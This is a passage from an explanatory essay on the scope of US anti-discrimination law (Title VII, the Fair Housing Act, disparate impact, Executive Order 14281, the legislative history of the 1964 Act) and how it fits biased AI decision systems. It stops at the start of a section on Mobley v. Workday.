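# The scope of US anti-discrimination law and its fit for AI decisions outside employment, education and housing

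## The statutes, the traits they protect and the two kinds of discrimination

US anti-discrimination law is a collection of separate statutes that forbid certain organisations to treat people worse because of traits such as race, sex, age or disability. Congress has never passed a general ban. Each federal statute covers particular decisions (hiring, renting, lending), particular actors (employers, landlords, bodies that take federal money) and its own list of protected traits. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection binds governments but not private companies. States also have their own laws, some of them broader. The federal statutes predate the widespread use of machine learning, but they apply whether a person or software makes the decision, as the textbook chapter *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* explains.

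Suppose five organisations buy the same face-matching tool, which checks whether a camera image and a stored photograph show the same person, and it makes more errors on Black women than on white men. An employer uses it to check applicants' identities before a video interview, a landlord to open the front door of a block of flats, a public school to admit students to an online exam, a shop to look for suspected shoplifters among its customers, and a police force to identify a suspect from a picture. If the tool makes an error on a Black woman, her legal position is different in each case.

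She can use Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 against the employer. It covers both race and sex and does not require her to prove that anyone meant to disadvantage her. The Fair Housing Act gives her much the same protection against the landlord. The school almost certainly takes federal money, so Title VI of the 1964 Act (race) and Title IX of the Education Amendments of 1972 (sex) both apply, but she would have to prove intent in her own lawsuit. Federal law protects her much less in the shop. Title II of the 1964 Act lists the businesses it covers and omits most shops, so she would have to rely on Section 1981, an 1866 statute about the right to make contracts, which requires proof of intent and does not cover sex. She can invoke the equal protection guarantee against the police, but courts require proof of a discriminatory purpose.

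### The main federal statutes

Eleven federal provisions matter most. In the rows below, a "recipient" is a body that receives federal money and must follow the anti-discrimination conditions attached to it. "Unintended effects" are harms that fall more heavily on one group although nobody targeted that group.

| Statute and year | Actors and decisions | Protected traits | Do unintended effects count? | Who may sue |
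|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1981 (1866) | Anyone, public or private, who makes or enforces contracts | Race, including ancestry; in many courts also non-citizenship | No | The injured person |
| Title II, Civil Rights Act (1964) | Hotels, restaurants, petrol stations, theatres and similar listed businesses | Race, colour, religion, national origin | Unsettled | The injured person, for a court order but no damages; the Attorney General |
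| Title VI, Civil Rights Act (1964) | Recipients, in all their programmes | Race, colour, national origin | Not in private suits | The injured person, for intentional discrimination; federal agencies can also withdraw funds |
| Title VII, Civil Rights Act (1964) | Employers with 15 or more employees, employment agencies, unions | Race, colour, religion, sex (including pregnancy), national origin | Yes, by statute | The injured person, after a complaint to the federal employment agency; that agency; the Justice Department |
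| Age Discrimination in Employment Act (1967) | Employers with 20 or more employees, employment agencies, unions | Age, from 40 upwards | Yes for employees; courts disagree about applicants | The injured person, after a complaint to the agency; the agency |
| Fair Housing Act (1968) | Sale, rental, advertising and financing of homes | Race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, disability, having children | Yes, by a 2015 Supreme Court ruling | The injured person; the housing and justice departments |
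| Title IX (1972) | Education programmes of recipients | Sex | Generally not in private suits | The injured person; federal agencies can also withdraw funds |
| Section 504, Rehabilitation Act (1973) | Recipients and federal agencies | Disability | In part; courts disagree how far | The injured person; federal agencies can also withdraw funds |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (1974) | Lenders and others who grant credit | Race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance, use of consumer credit rights | Disputed | The applicant; financial regulators; the Justice Department |
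| Americans with Disabilities Act (1990) | Employers with 15 or more employees, state and local governments, businesses open to the public | Disability | Yes in employment; in part elsewhere | The injured person (against shops and similar businesses, for an order but no damages); federal agencies |
| Section 1557, Affordable Care Act (2010) | Health programmes that receive federal money or that federal agencies run | Race, colour, national origin, sex, age, disability | Unsettled, and may differ by trait | The injured person; the health department |

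A person has a claim under a statute only if their case matches every column. Ride-hailing platforms dismiss drivers because of passengers' ratings, and passengers may well mark drivers down for their race. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* notes that Title VII doesn't apply, because the platforms treat drivers as contractors and the statute protects employees. A business can also be covered by one statute but not another. A clothing shop is a public accommodation (a business open to the public that a civil rights statute lists or defines as covered) under the Americans with Disabilities Act but usually not under Title II. A blind customer can therefore bring a federal claim for disability discrimination by the shop, while a Muslim customer usually can't use Title II to bring one for religious discrimination.

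The last column covers the private right of action, which lets an injured person go to court without waiting for the government. All eleven provisions allow one in some form, but under Title VI it covers only intentional discrimination. The Supreme Court decided that in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), and after that only the agencies that hand out federal money could act on unintended effects under that title.

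### Disparate treatment

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. The plainest form is an explicit rule. The *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, from the Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states, gives the example of a policy that women cannot be police officers.

Few employers now write such rules down, so courts let people prove the motive indirectly. Under *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), a rejected applicant typically shows that she was qualified, that she was turned down for no obvious reason, and that the employer kept looking for someone else. The employer must then give a lawful reason. The applicant wins if she persuades the court that this reason is a pretext and that the trait was the real reason. Statistics showing that the employer has long hired almost nobody from one group can help her, as evidence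 of a practice. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that the law protects everyone equally and rejected the extra requirement that some courts had set for white, male or heterosexual plaintiffs.

In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about a hiring preference for veterans that shut out most women, the Supreme Court held that foreseeing the effect on women was not enough to prove intentional discrimination. The state had to have acted at least partly "because of" that effect. By that reasoning, if a company learns that its software rejects more Black applicants but keeps it because it is cheap, those facts alone do not establish intentional discrimination.

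### Disparate impact, from Griggs to the 1991 Act

The company in that last example falls under disparate impact, which means a neutral practice that harms one protected group more than others without sufficient justification, regardless of intent.

The Supreme Court first recognised disparate-impact discrimination in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test for its better jobs. Both requirements excluded Black workers at a higher rate, and neither was significantly related to doing the work well. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), calls that finding controversial because the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect.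 The Supreme Court accepted the finding but still ruled for the workers. It held that Title VII also forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", unless the employer can show a business need for them.

*Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989) narrowed this. At an Alaskan salmon cannery most of the cannery workers were not white and most of the people in other jobs were. The Court held that such an imbalance proves nothing by itself. The workers had to name the particular practice that caused it, and they also had to carry the burden of persuading the court that the practice lacked a business justification. Congress answered with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into the text of Title VII for the first time. It kept the duty to name a practice and moved the burden of justification back to the employer. A case now has three stages:

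1. The worker shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refuses an alternative that would serve its purpose as well and do less harm.

Under an exception in the 1991 Act, a court may treat a whole decision process as a single practice if the worker shows that its parts cannot be separated for analysis. This could matter a good deal for AI models that have thousands of inputs and no rule a person can read. Under the same Act, a worker who wins a disparate-impact claim can get the job and back pay, but not the compensatory or punitive damages available for intentional discrimination.

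Of these statutes, only Title VII sets out the three stages in its text. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, says the age, housing and disability statutes also allow disparate-impact claims, as do state laws in California, Washington and Delaware. Age claims are easier to defend against, since an employer need only point to a reasonable factor other than age. It is unsettled whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows disparate-impact claims. According to Orrick (2025), another law firm, state attorneys general have told the federal consumer finance regulator that it does, opposing the regulator's proposal to drop such claims.

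### A worked example and the four-fifths guideline

Take an employer that puts 500 white and 500 Black applicants through software that scores recorded interviews. The software passes 300 of the white applicants (60%) and 210 of the Black applicants (42%). The usual first calculation divides the lower rate by the higher:

0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70

The standard comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the employment statutes, adopted them in 1978 with the Labor Department, the Justice Department and the Civil Service Commission. Under the guidelines, the enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths (0.80) of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Here four-fifths of 60% is 48%, or 240 Black applicants, which is 30 more than the software selected.

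This is evidence only for the first of the three stages. It does not show intent, and it does not show that the employer broke the law, because the employer can still justify the software. The ratio also does not account for chance. If there had been 50 applicants in each group, with 30 and 21 passing, the ratio would again be 0.70, but chance would produce a gap that large about 7 times in 100, and courts commonly look for a gap that chance would produce fewer than 5 times in 100. With 500 applicants in each group and the same pass rates, chance would produce such a gap less than once in a million times.

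A ratio above 0.80 does not guarantee safety either. If 10,000 people in each group apply and 60% and 57% pass, the ratio is 0.95, yet chance would almost never produce that difference. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is significant both statistically and in practice. The ratio also depends on which outcome is counted. A face-matching tool that correctly verifies 98% of white applicants and 94% of Black applicants has a ratio of 0.96, but it wrongly rejects 2% of white applicants and 6% of Black applicants, a rate three times as high. The four-fifths calculation on pass rates is therefore close to useless for systems that are usually right but occasionally badly wrong, as many computer vision systems are.

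At the second stage, the guidelines call for a validation study. The employer might show that people with higher interview scores later did better work (criterion-related validity), that the interview samples the tasks of the job (content validity), or that it measures a trait important to the job (construct validity). At the third stage, the employer loses if it refuses to switch to an available alternative, such as a version of the software that predicts performance just as well and passes 58% of white and 50% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.86.

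The guidelines have never had the force of a statute. The EEOC says its power to make binding rules under Title VII is limited to procedure, record-keeping and reporting. Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, reports that the agency's 2026 agenda includes rescinding the guidelines, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* adds that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Rescission would remove the agency's threshold, but a plaintiff's expert could still present the same arithmetic to a judge.

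### Why complaints about AI depend on disparate impact

An automated system usually applies the same procedure to everyone, and its developer has rarely told it to consider race or sex, so a plaintiff who must prove motive has little evidence. *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI*, by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, traces unequal results to causes that involve no such motive. Some face recognition tools worked well on light-skinned men and badly on dark-skinned women, possibly because the training photographs included too few women and people of colour. Amazon trained a recruiting system on ten years of CVs from a mostly male workforce, and the system learned to rate women lower. A lending model that uses postcodes can sort people by race even when race is not an input, because American neighbourhoods are still segregated.

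Courts have begun to make the same distinction. Derek Mobley, a rejected job applicant, sued Workday, which makes screening software. In 2024, a federal judge dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but allowed his disparate-impact claims to continue.

Disparate impact claims also help plaintiffs get evidence. Outsiders cannot inspect a proprietary model, but a plausible claim about its effects gives the plaintiff access to documents and data through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant material. The Leadership Conference points out that this can expose a model that does use race or sex directly. The plaintiff could then bring an intentional discrimination claim. The third stage of the test, which concerns better alternatives, is also unusually well suited to AI. For most prediction problems, developers can build many models that are about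 equally accurate but treat groups differently, which researchers call model multiplicity. Developers may be able to find a better alternative by changing some inputs and retraining the model, whereas replacing an intelligence test in 1971 meant designing a new one.

The Leadership Conference is a coalition of advocacy groups, and most of its examples are settlements or unfinished suits. They are good evidence that companies will pay, and sometimes alter a product, when they face a disparate-impact claim. They are weak evidence of how judges will treat a model's justification at the second stage, because hardly any case has got that far. The argument from motive is still solid, and it is why the table's fourth column matters. Employment and housing law cover unintended effects. Section 1981 does not, private plaintiffs cannot sue over them under Title VI, and it is uncertain whether Title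 II and Section 1557 cover them. Someone harmed by a biased system in a shop or a clinic may therefore have no usable claim, even if a statute names her trait.

### Executive Order 14281 and the replies to it

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), on April 23, 2025. The order sets a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", but Section 4 gives a milder instruction, directing all agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of statutes and regulations to the extent that they include such liability. The order also revoked the 1966 and 1973 presidential approvals of parts of the Justice Department's Title VI regulations. Agencies had 45 days to review pending cases and 90 days to review existing consent judgments, according to Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive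 Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*.

The main reason given is that the doctrine causes the discrimination it is meant to prevent. Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Issues Executive Order Deprioritizing Disparate Impact Theory of Discrimination* (2025) quotes the order's claim that employers who fear a lawsuit over unequal results will "consider race and engage in racial balancing". The White House, in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), described the doctrine as a theory that differences in outcome indicate unlawful discrimination. That description leaves out the later stages of the test, under which an employer with a valid, job-related practice and no better alternative is not liable, however large the difference.

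The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, made the case with more care in June 2026. Its best example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better and the city feared a disparate-impact suit. The firefighters who lost their promotions sued and won. The Supreme Court held that the city needed a strong basis in evidence for expecting to lose a disparate-impact suit and did not have one, so one can read the case as proof that the law already punishes racial balancing. The Office argues instead that the mere threat of liability was enough to make the city discriminate, since it faced no real liability. Both readings are fair, but one case can't show how often employers respond as New Haven did.

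To avoid that pressure, the Office would keep disparate impact only to detect hidden intent. It would presume that aptitude tests, background checks and similar procedures are job-related, and an employer would need to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid purpose. Workers would have to prove causation from the first pleading and produce an alternative that is equally effective, taking cost into account. They would lose if the alternative's cost or effectiveness were reasonably debatable. The Office also objects to validation studies and counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for a criterion-related study alone.

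Under this reading, the employer using the interview software above could win by showing that scoring interviews is a sensible way to choose staff. The applicants would then need an alternative model whose merits nobody could reasonably dispute, and few could produce one. The reading is also hard to reconcile with the 1991 Act, in which Congress tied the meaning of "alternative employment practice" to the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*. The Office relies on *Wards Cove* for its strict version, although similar words appear in a 1988 plurality opinion.

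Civil rights groups reject the order's premise. The Leadership Conference, in a chapter on the order titled "Fundamentally Misunderstanding the Law", argues that the doctrine serves the order's stated aim of restoring merit, because it removes arbitrary barriers. A test that does not predict good work keeps out good workers. On this view, the threat of liability also gives developers a reason to test a model for unequal results before they sell it, a benefit the order does not account for.

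State governments responded in September 2026. The California Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* (2026), announced the guidance as a reminder that existing protections remain in place "despite federal attacks". In the guidance, the Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states describe disparate impact as longstanding and constitutional, and stress that a business can justify an unequal effect by its specific needs. They write that neither the President nor an agency can rewrite a law that Congress passed. The National Fair Housing Alliance, in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (2026), welcomed the guidance, which covers housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare. The guidance creates no new rights, as stated in a footnote, but it is useful as notice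 that 14 offices with the power to sue intend to keep using the doctrine.

### What the order can and cannot change

The executive order has had large effects on the federal agencies it directs. The EEOC dropped its pending disparate-impact cases and cut funding to state agencies that brought similar ones, according to the National Law Review. DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition* reports that the EEOC also stopped investigating complaints based only on disparate impact from September 30, 2025. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations in December 2025, and the housing department proposed in January 2026 to delete its own disparate-impact rules, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*.

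Title VII still contains the three stages, and *Griggs* and the 2015 housing decision still bind the lower courts. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, overrule a judgment or stop a private person from suing, as the CHRO Association's *Trump Administration Takes Aim at Disparate Impact* acknowledges. The June 2026 opinion binds only the EEOC, which requested it, according to Workforce Bulletin's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. State disparate-impact laws also survive for now. The order told the Attorney General to determine whether federal authority overrides them, as the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability* notes, but California and New York have since written the doctrine into their own law.

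A right to sue is less useful without an agency's help. The EEOC can investigate for free and demand an employer's records before any lawsuit starts. A rejected applicant on her own usually sees only a rejection email and cannot know each group's pass rate. The withdrawal of federal enforcement therefore does the most harm in AI cases, where the whole claim depends on statistics that the company holds.

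The Supreme Court could go further than any order. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), it held that a section of the Voting Rights Act, which Congress had amended to prohibit discriminatory results, imposes liability only where the circumstances support a strong inference of intentional discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel bases its reading of Title VII on that decision. If the Court agrees, the text of the 1991 Act will not change, but most claims about biased software will fail at the second stage.

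## Why Congress singled out jobs, schools and homes

Congress can pass a law only if the Constitution gives it the power, and no clause of the Constitution mentions discrimination by private companies. Congress's first broad attempt to forbid such discrimination, the Civil Rights Act of 1875, failed for that reason. The Act gave people of every race an equal right to use inns, public transport and theatres, and anyone who turned them away owed them $500. Five disputes under the Act reached the Supreme Court together: two about inns, two about theatres, and one about a railway conductor in Tennessee who refused to let a Black woman ride in the ladies' carriage.

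In the *Civil Rights Cases* (1883), the Supreme Court struck down the Act's main provisions as they applied in the states. Because the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantees begin with the words "No State shall", the Court reasoned that Congress could use it to correct state laws and the acts of state officials, but not to write rules for private people. It also held that refusing someone a room or a seat was not a remnant of slavery, so Congress could not ban it under the Thirteenth Amendment. Justice Harlan dissented alone, arguing that railways, inns and theatres perform public functions. The Court left open whether Congress could use its power over interstate commerce to ban discrimination in transport between states. Congress did not pass another law opening hotels and theatres to everyone until 1964.

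### The bill of 1963 and 1964

President Kennedy sent Congress a civil rights bill in June 1963, after police violence against young protesters in Birmingham, Alabama. Its drafters based the public accommodations part on commerce. The U.S. Senate's *Interstate Public Accommodations Act of 1963* (1963), a committee print of that part, begins with findings about Black travellers who drove long distances to find a bed or a meal, companies that could not persuade skilled staff to move to segregated towns, and boycotts that reduced the flow of goods to shops. The draft came close to a general rule for consumer businesses. It covered hotels and cinemas, but also "any retail shop, department store, market, drugstore" and any other business that sold goods or services to the public, if it had a link to interstate commerce.

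On June 26, Robert Kennedy told a House subcommittee that the administration would narrow the rule by exempting small stores and tourist homes, according to the news report *Attorney General Makes Concession on Civil Rights Legislation*. The subcommittee instead approved a stronger bill in October, which angered the Republicans whose votes the administration needed. According to *Delivering on a Dream*, the House's history of the Act, the compromise that followed trimmed the subcommittee's version and added a Republican proposal on fair employment, which became Title VII. The Judiciary Committee approved the compromise by 20 votes to 14. In his *Statement by the President Following Action on the Civil Rights Bill* (1963), President Kennedy listed the areas it covered as voting, education, public accommodations, employment and federal programmes, but did not mention housing.

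By the time the House passed the bill in February 1964, it no longer covered most shops either. *House Clears Bipartisan 1964 Bill, 290-130*, an account written at the time, notes that the text did not specifically cover retail stores, barber shops or bowling alleys, although it did cover a store with a lunch counter. Southern senators then held up the bill for 57 days of debate, until 71 senators voted to end the filibuster, four more than the rules required. President Johnson signed it on July 2, 1964.

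### A motel, a barbecue restaurant and the commerce power

The owner of a large whites-only motel in Atlanta sued to block the new law, arguing that Congress had exceeded its power over commerce, taken away his freedom to choose his customers and subjected him to involuntary servitude. The Supreme Court rejected every argument in December 1964. In its opinion, reprinted in Teaching American History's *Heart of Atlanta Motel v. United States*, the Court asked only whether Congress had a rational basis for finding that discrimination by motels affected commerce, and whether it had chosen reasonable means to stop it. Three-quarters of the motel's guests were travelling between states, and Congress had heard that Black travellers needed a special guidebook to find lodging. The Court did not follow the 1883 decision because the government had not relied on the commerce power in that case.

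Ollie's Barbecue, a family restaurant in Birmingham, was a harder case because nobody claimed that interstate travellers ate there. It sold takeaway food to Black customers but had refused them tables since 1927. Its link to interstate commerce was its meat. According to the opinion in FindLaw's *Katzenbach v. McClung* (2024), the restaurant bought about $150,000 of food in a year, including $69,683 of meat that its supplier had obtained from outside Alabama. The Court accepted that this amount was insignificant on its own. It upheld the law because Congress could consider the combined effect of all restaurants that discriminated, which sold less food, discouraged travel and made towns less attractive to new industry.

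Supporters of the bill had chosen the commerce power because it was safe. The Supreme Court had upheld every commerce regulation it had reviewed since 1937, as Karst notes in *Heart of Atlanta Motel v. United States 379 U.S. 241 (1964)*, but some people found it "artificial" and "demeaning" to defend racial equality as a matter of trade. Justice Douglas wanted the Court to rely on the Fourteenth Amendment instead. The majority relied on the commerce power alone and so avoided reconsidering the 1883 decision, according to the encyclopedia entry *Heart of Atlanta Motel v. United States (1964)*.

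The constitutional power Congress relied on affected the statute's wording. Title II lists the businesses it covers and, for most of them, states the link to commerce that brings them under the law. Another provision of the same title, based on the Fourteenth Amendment, has no list and forbids segregation at "any establishment or place" if state or local law requires it.

Since the 1960s, however, the sectoral pattern has mostly been Congress's choice. The commerce power would have let Congress cover shops, which it left out. In *McClung*, the Court said that this power extends to retail establishments, and a department store buys far more from other states than Ollie's did. The Court gave Congress a second route in 1968, when it abandoned the 1883 reading of the Thirteenth Amendment in *Jones v. Alfred H. Mayer Co.* and held that Congress may ban private racial discrimination as a relic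 of slavery. That is why Section 1981 can reach private contracts in any sector.

### Federal money with conditions attached

Titles VI and IX rest on a different power, which lets Congress spend money for the general welfare and attach conditions to it. An organisation can avoid the conditions by refusing the money. Emanuel Celler, who managed the 1964 bill in the House, defended Title VI "as a matter of simple justice", since Black taxpayers were helping to pay for segregated hospitals where their own babies were less likely to survive. A rival amendment would have let officials decide whether to cut off funds. William McCulloch, the senior Republican on the Judiciary Committee, said he would stop supporting the bill if the amendment passed, and the House rejected the amendment by 206 votes to 80.

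The House accepted two limits. An agency must give Congress 30 days' notice before it cuts off funds, and Title VI does not apply to federal contracts of insurance or guarantee. A bank or lender is therefore not a recipient just because the government insures its deposits or mortgages. The insurance exclusion mattered a great deal for housing, where much federal support came as mortgage insurance. Celler also assured members that the title did not cover direct payments to individuals, such as Social Security.

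In 1972, Title IX applied the same method to sex discrimination in education. Many elite colleges had not accepted women, as *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* recounts, and some that did held them to a higher standard. Yet Congress exempted undergraduate admissions at private colleges, so a private men's college could take federal money and continue to reject women. Title IX still governs how a private college treats the women it admits.

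Grove City College, a private college, accepted no direct federal funding and refused to sign a promise to obey Title IX, but some of its students paid their fees with federal grants. In *Grove City College v. Bell* (1984), the Supreme Court held that those grants made the college a recipient of federal funds, but that Title IX covered only the programme that received the money, the financial aid office. On that reading, Title IX would not stop a university with federally funded laboratories from discriminating in its sports teams.

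Congress reversed the second half of the ruling in the Civil Rights Restoration Act, passed over President Reagan's veto in March 1988. If any part of a college, school system or state agency receives federal money, the conditions now apply to all of its operations. They cover the whole of a private company only if the aid goes to the company as a whole, or if its main business is education, health care, housing, social services or parks and recreation. A hospital company that takes federal money must therefore obey Title VI in its billing software as well as in its patient care. Other companies must meet the conditions only at the plant or other separate facility that gets the aid.

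Grove City College later left the federal student aid programmes, so Title IX does not bind it. Because the obligation depends on the recipient's consent, the courts treat it much like a contract. In *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022), the Supreme Court refused a deaf and blind patient damages for emotional distress because such damages are not usual for breach of contract. Many people whom a recipient humiliates without causing them financial loss therefore have little to sue for.

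### The exemptions and an agency without powers

Supporters of the bills also gave up coverage to win votes. Members of Congress gave the lodging exemption the nickname "Mrs Murphy", after an imaginary widow who takes in a few lodgers. The main exemptions are these:

| Exemption | Terms |
|---|---|
| Lodging, Title II | A building with no more than five rooms to let, if the proprietor lives there |
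| Owner-occupied housing, Fair Housing Act | A building for no more than four households, if the owner lives in one of the homes |
| Single-family houses, Fair Housing Act | An owner with no more than three such houses who uses no estate agent and no discriminatory advertisement |
| Private clubs | Title II exempts clubs not in fact open to the public; Title VII exempts genuine, tax-exempt membership clubs; the Fair Housing Act lets clubs reserve lodging for members |
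| Small employers, Title VII | At first, those with fewer than 100 employees, falling to 25 over three years; since 1972, those with fewer than 15 |

The housing exemptions do not make racial discrimination lawful, because the 1866 Act prohibits it and has no equivalent exemptions. Under federal law, a landlord covered by the "Mrs Murphy" exemption may turn away a lodger for being Catholic, but not for being Black.

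Senator Norris Cotton of New Hampshire wanted to keep the employer threshold at 100 permanently. He said that choosing an employee in a small business was almost like choosing a partner, which came "dangerously close to selecting a wife". His amendment would have removed about 8 million workers from the bill's protection and left 21 million covered. Hubert Humphrey, who managed the bill in the Senate, replied that a business with 25 employees had already lost most of its intimate character. The Senate rejected the amendment by 63 votes to 34. Under *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act 1964* (1964), an employer meets the present threshold only if it has the required number of employees on each working day in at least 20 weeks of a year.

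The original wording of Title VII gave the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforcement powers. The House version reduced these to seeking injunctions in court, and the Senate removed that power too. Occhialino and Vail, in a history of the agency, describe a compromise that left it to receive, investigate and conciliate complaints. Civil rights groups called it a "toothless tiger", according to the agency's *1965–1971*. Individuals had to bring their own lawsuits, while the Attorney General could sue over a pattern or practice of discrimination.

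By 1972, Congress had decided that voluntary compliance was not working. Liberal senators wanted the EEOC to be able to order companies to stop discriminating, while Southern senators wanted it to have no enforcement powers. The news report *Court Views Equal Opportunity Act Broadly* describes the power to sue, which the EEOC received, as a middle ground. The 1972 amendments also extended Title VII to governments and schools, according to the EEOC's *The 1970s*. The lawmakers behind the early compromise distrusted a federal agency, and their compromise had the lasting effect, probably unintended, of making private lawsuits central to Title VII.

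### Homes, credit and disability

The House passed a fair housing bill in 1966, but it died in the Senate. The Senate passed a new one on March 11, 1968, and the House had not yet approved it when a gunman killed Martin Luther King on April 4. Riots followed in more than a hundred cities. The House approved the bill on April 10, and President Johnson signed it the next day. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* says that the assassination provided the impetus for the Act. This is right about the House vote, but the Senate had acted more than three weeks before King's death.

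The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 came from the women's movement. Lenders commonly made a woman reapply for credit when she married, usually in her husband's name. The Act at first covered only sex and marital status. Congress added race, religion, national origin and age in 1976, although banks had refused loans in Black neighbourhoods for decades. The Fair Housing Act already covered race in home loans, but until then no credit statute specifically protected Black people who wanted a car loan or a credit card.

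Disability rights campaigners first won a ban on discrimination by recipients of federal money, in the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, and then worked for years to get a statute modelled on the 1964 Act. Congress passed the Americans with Disabilities Act in 1990, expressly invoking the commerce power and the Fourteenth Amendment. It defined public accommodations far more broadly than in 1964, listing shops, banks, hospitals and insurers' offices. The Act goes beyond equal treatment, often requiring a business to change its practices or premises for a disabled customer. If Congress could impose that duty on shops, it could also have forbidden them to discriminate by religion.

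### Four explanations, tested on shops and insurance

*Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* gives two reasons why Congress chose employment, education and housing: they greatly affect the course of a person's life, and people had deliberately used them to keep certain groups in a lower position. The legal philosopher Sophia Moreau has developed the first idea. In *Faces of Inequality* (2020), she argues that discrimination can be wrong because it denies someone a basic good, which is one that a person needs to take part in society as an equal. Jobs, schooling and homes are clear examples of such goods.

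This justifies the list better than it explains how the list came about. Whether someone can drive to work or leave anything to their children can depend on insurance, yet no federal statute specifically addresses racial discrimination in car or life insurance. Cinemas, which matter much less, have been on the list since 1964. Moreau's theory can account for cinemas, since a cinema that turns someone away fails to treat them as an equal. But so does a shop that turns someone away, so the theory would put shops on the list too.

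The history of segregation fits the 1964 and 1968 Acts more closely. Southern states kept Black people out of white schools, hotels and restaurants, and property owners signed contracts not to sell homes to them. Segregation explains less well why the Acts left out retail stores and life insurance, which also had long-standing and open racial discrimination. Many Southern department stores sold to Black customers but would not let them try on clothes, and life insurers charged Black customers more from the 1880s onwards.

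Respect for private choice explains the exemptions well. Mrs Murphy lives with her lodgers, a club's members choose one another, and Cotton described a small firm in almost domestic terms. Tarunabh Khaitan's *A Theory of Discrimination Law* (2015) similarly argues that the duty not to discriminate belongs with bodies that are sufficiently public, such as governments, employers, landlords and sellers of goods and services. By that test, a department store should have come under the law before a family restaurant like Ollie's.

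The principle that owners should be free to choose their customers cannot explain the pattern either, because Congress and the Court rejected it for motels. Its history is also disputed. Joseph Singer argues in *No Right to Exclude* (1996) that before the Civil War the common law may have required any business that held itself open to the public to serve whoever came, and that courts narrowed this duty to innkeepers and carriers only after Black people had gained civil rights. If he is right, the freedom to refuse customers that Congress left to shopkeepers in 1964 is partly a product of segregation. Organised business did not insist on that freedom. *House Clears Bipartisan 1964 Bill, 290-130* reports that the National Association of Manufacturers and the Chamber of Commerce played no significant part in the House fight because they cared more about a tax bill.

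The simplest explanation is that legislators responded to the campaigns of their time. In 1960, Black students sat down at the lunch counter of a Woolworth's store in Greensboro, North Carolina, that would sell them goods but not serve them a meal. The sit-ins spread across the South. Title II closely matches that protest, since it covers lunch counters and usually covers a store only if it has one. Humphrey told the Senate that discrimination in shops was generally "not as troublesome a problem" and would soon end voluntarily once hotels and restaurants had desegregated. The later statutes also fit this explanation. The women's movement won a credit law that at first left out race, and disabled people won a law whose list of covered businesses included shops.

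This is the best explanation of which sectors Congress chose and when, though it is easy to fit to any law afterward. It also does not fully explain the treatment of insurance. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, general federal laws do not apply when they would impair a state's regulation of insurance, so Congress was used to leaving the industry to the states. Even in 1990, it allowed insurers to keep classifying risks under state law. Judges have also contributed to the gaps. In *The Customer Caste*, Suja Thomas argues that courts wrongly narrowed both Title II and Section 1981, partly by importing doctrines from employment cases and demanding something close to a formal contract. Humphrey's prediction about shops proved wrong, but Congress has never added them to Title II.

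### Rules fitted to a sector

Writing a separate statute for each sector lets Congress address the particular ways people discriminate there. The Fair Housing Act covers loans to buy, build, improve or repair a home, because a right to buy is of little use to someone who cannot borrow. It also forbids estate agents to mislead or discourage buyers, and bans advertisements that indicate a preference, which can include using only white models or advertising only in certain areas. A general law against unfair treatment might cover all of this, but a tenant would have to persuade a judge of each point. The detailed rules have also remained useful as technology has changed, since the ban on discriminatory advertising was written for newspapers but applies to online platforms too.

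Laws limited to jobs, schools and homes don't help people whose problem lies elsewhere. Xiang and Raji (2019) point out in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* that machine learning researchers often study bias in products that no such statute covers. Sectoral laws also treat each decision separately, although the harms build on one another. Someone who pays more for car insurance may have to turn down a job across town, and then be unable to afford rent near a better school. Title VII covers the employer and the Fair Housing Act covers the landlord, but neither covers the car insurer.

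## Workday and AI screening of job applicants

Derek Mobley, the rejected applicant mentioned above, filed *Mobley v. Workday* in February 2023. The case is the main test so far of how employment law applies to AI screening. As of December 2026, no court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates. The rulings concern whom applicants can sue, which applicants can sue, and whether they can sue together.

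### The software and the first plaintiff

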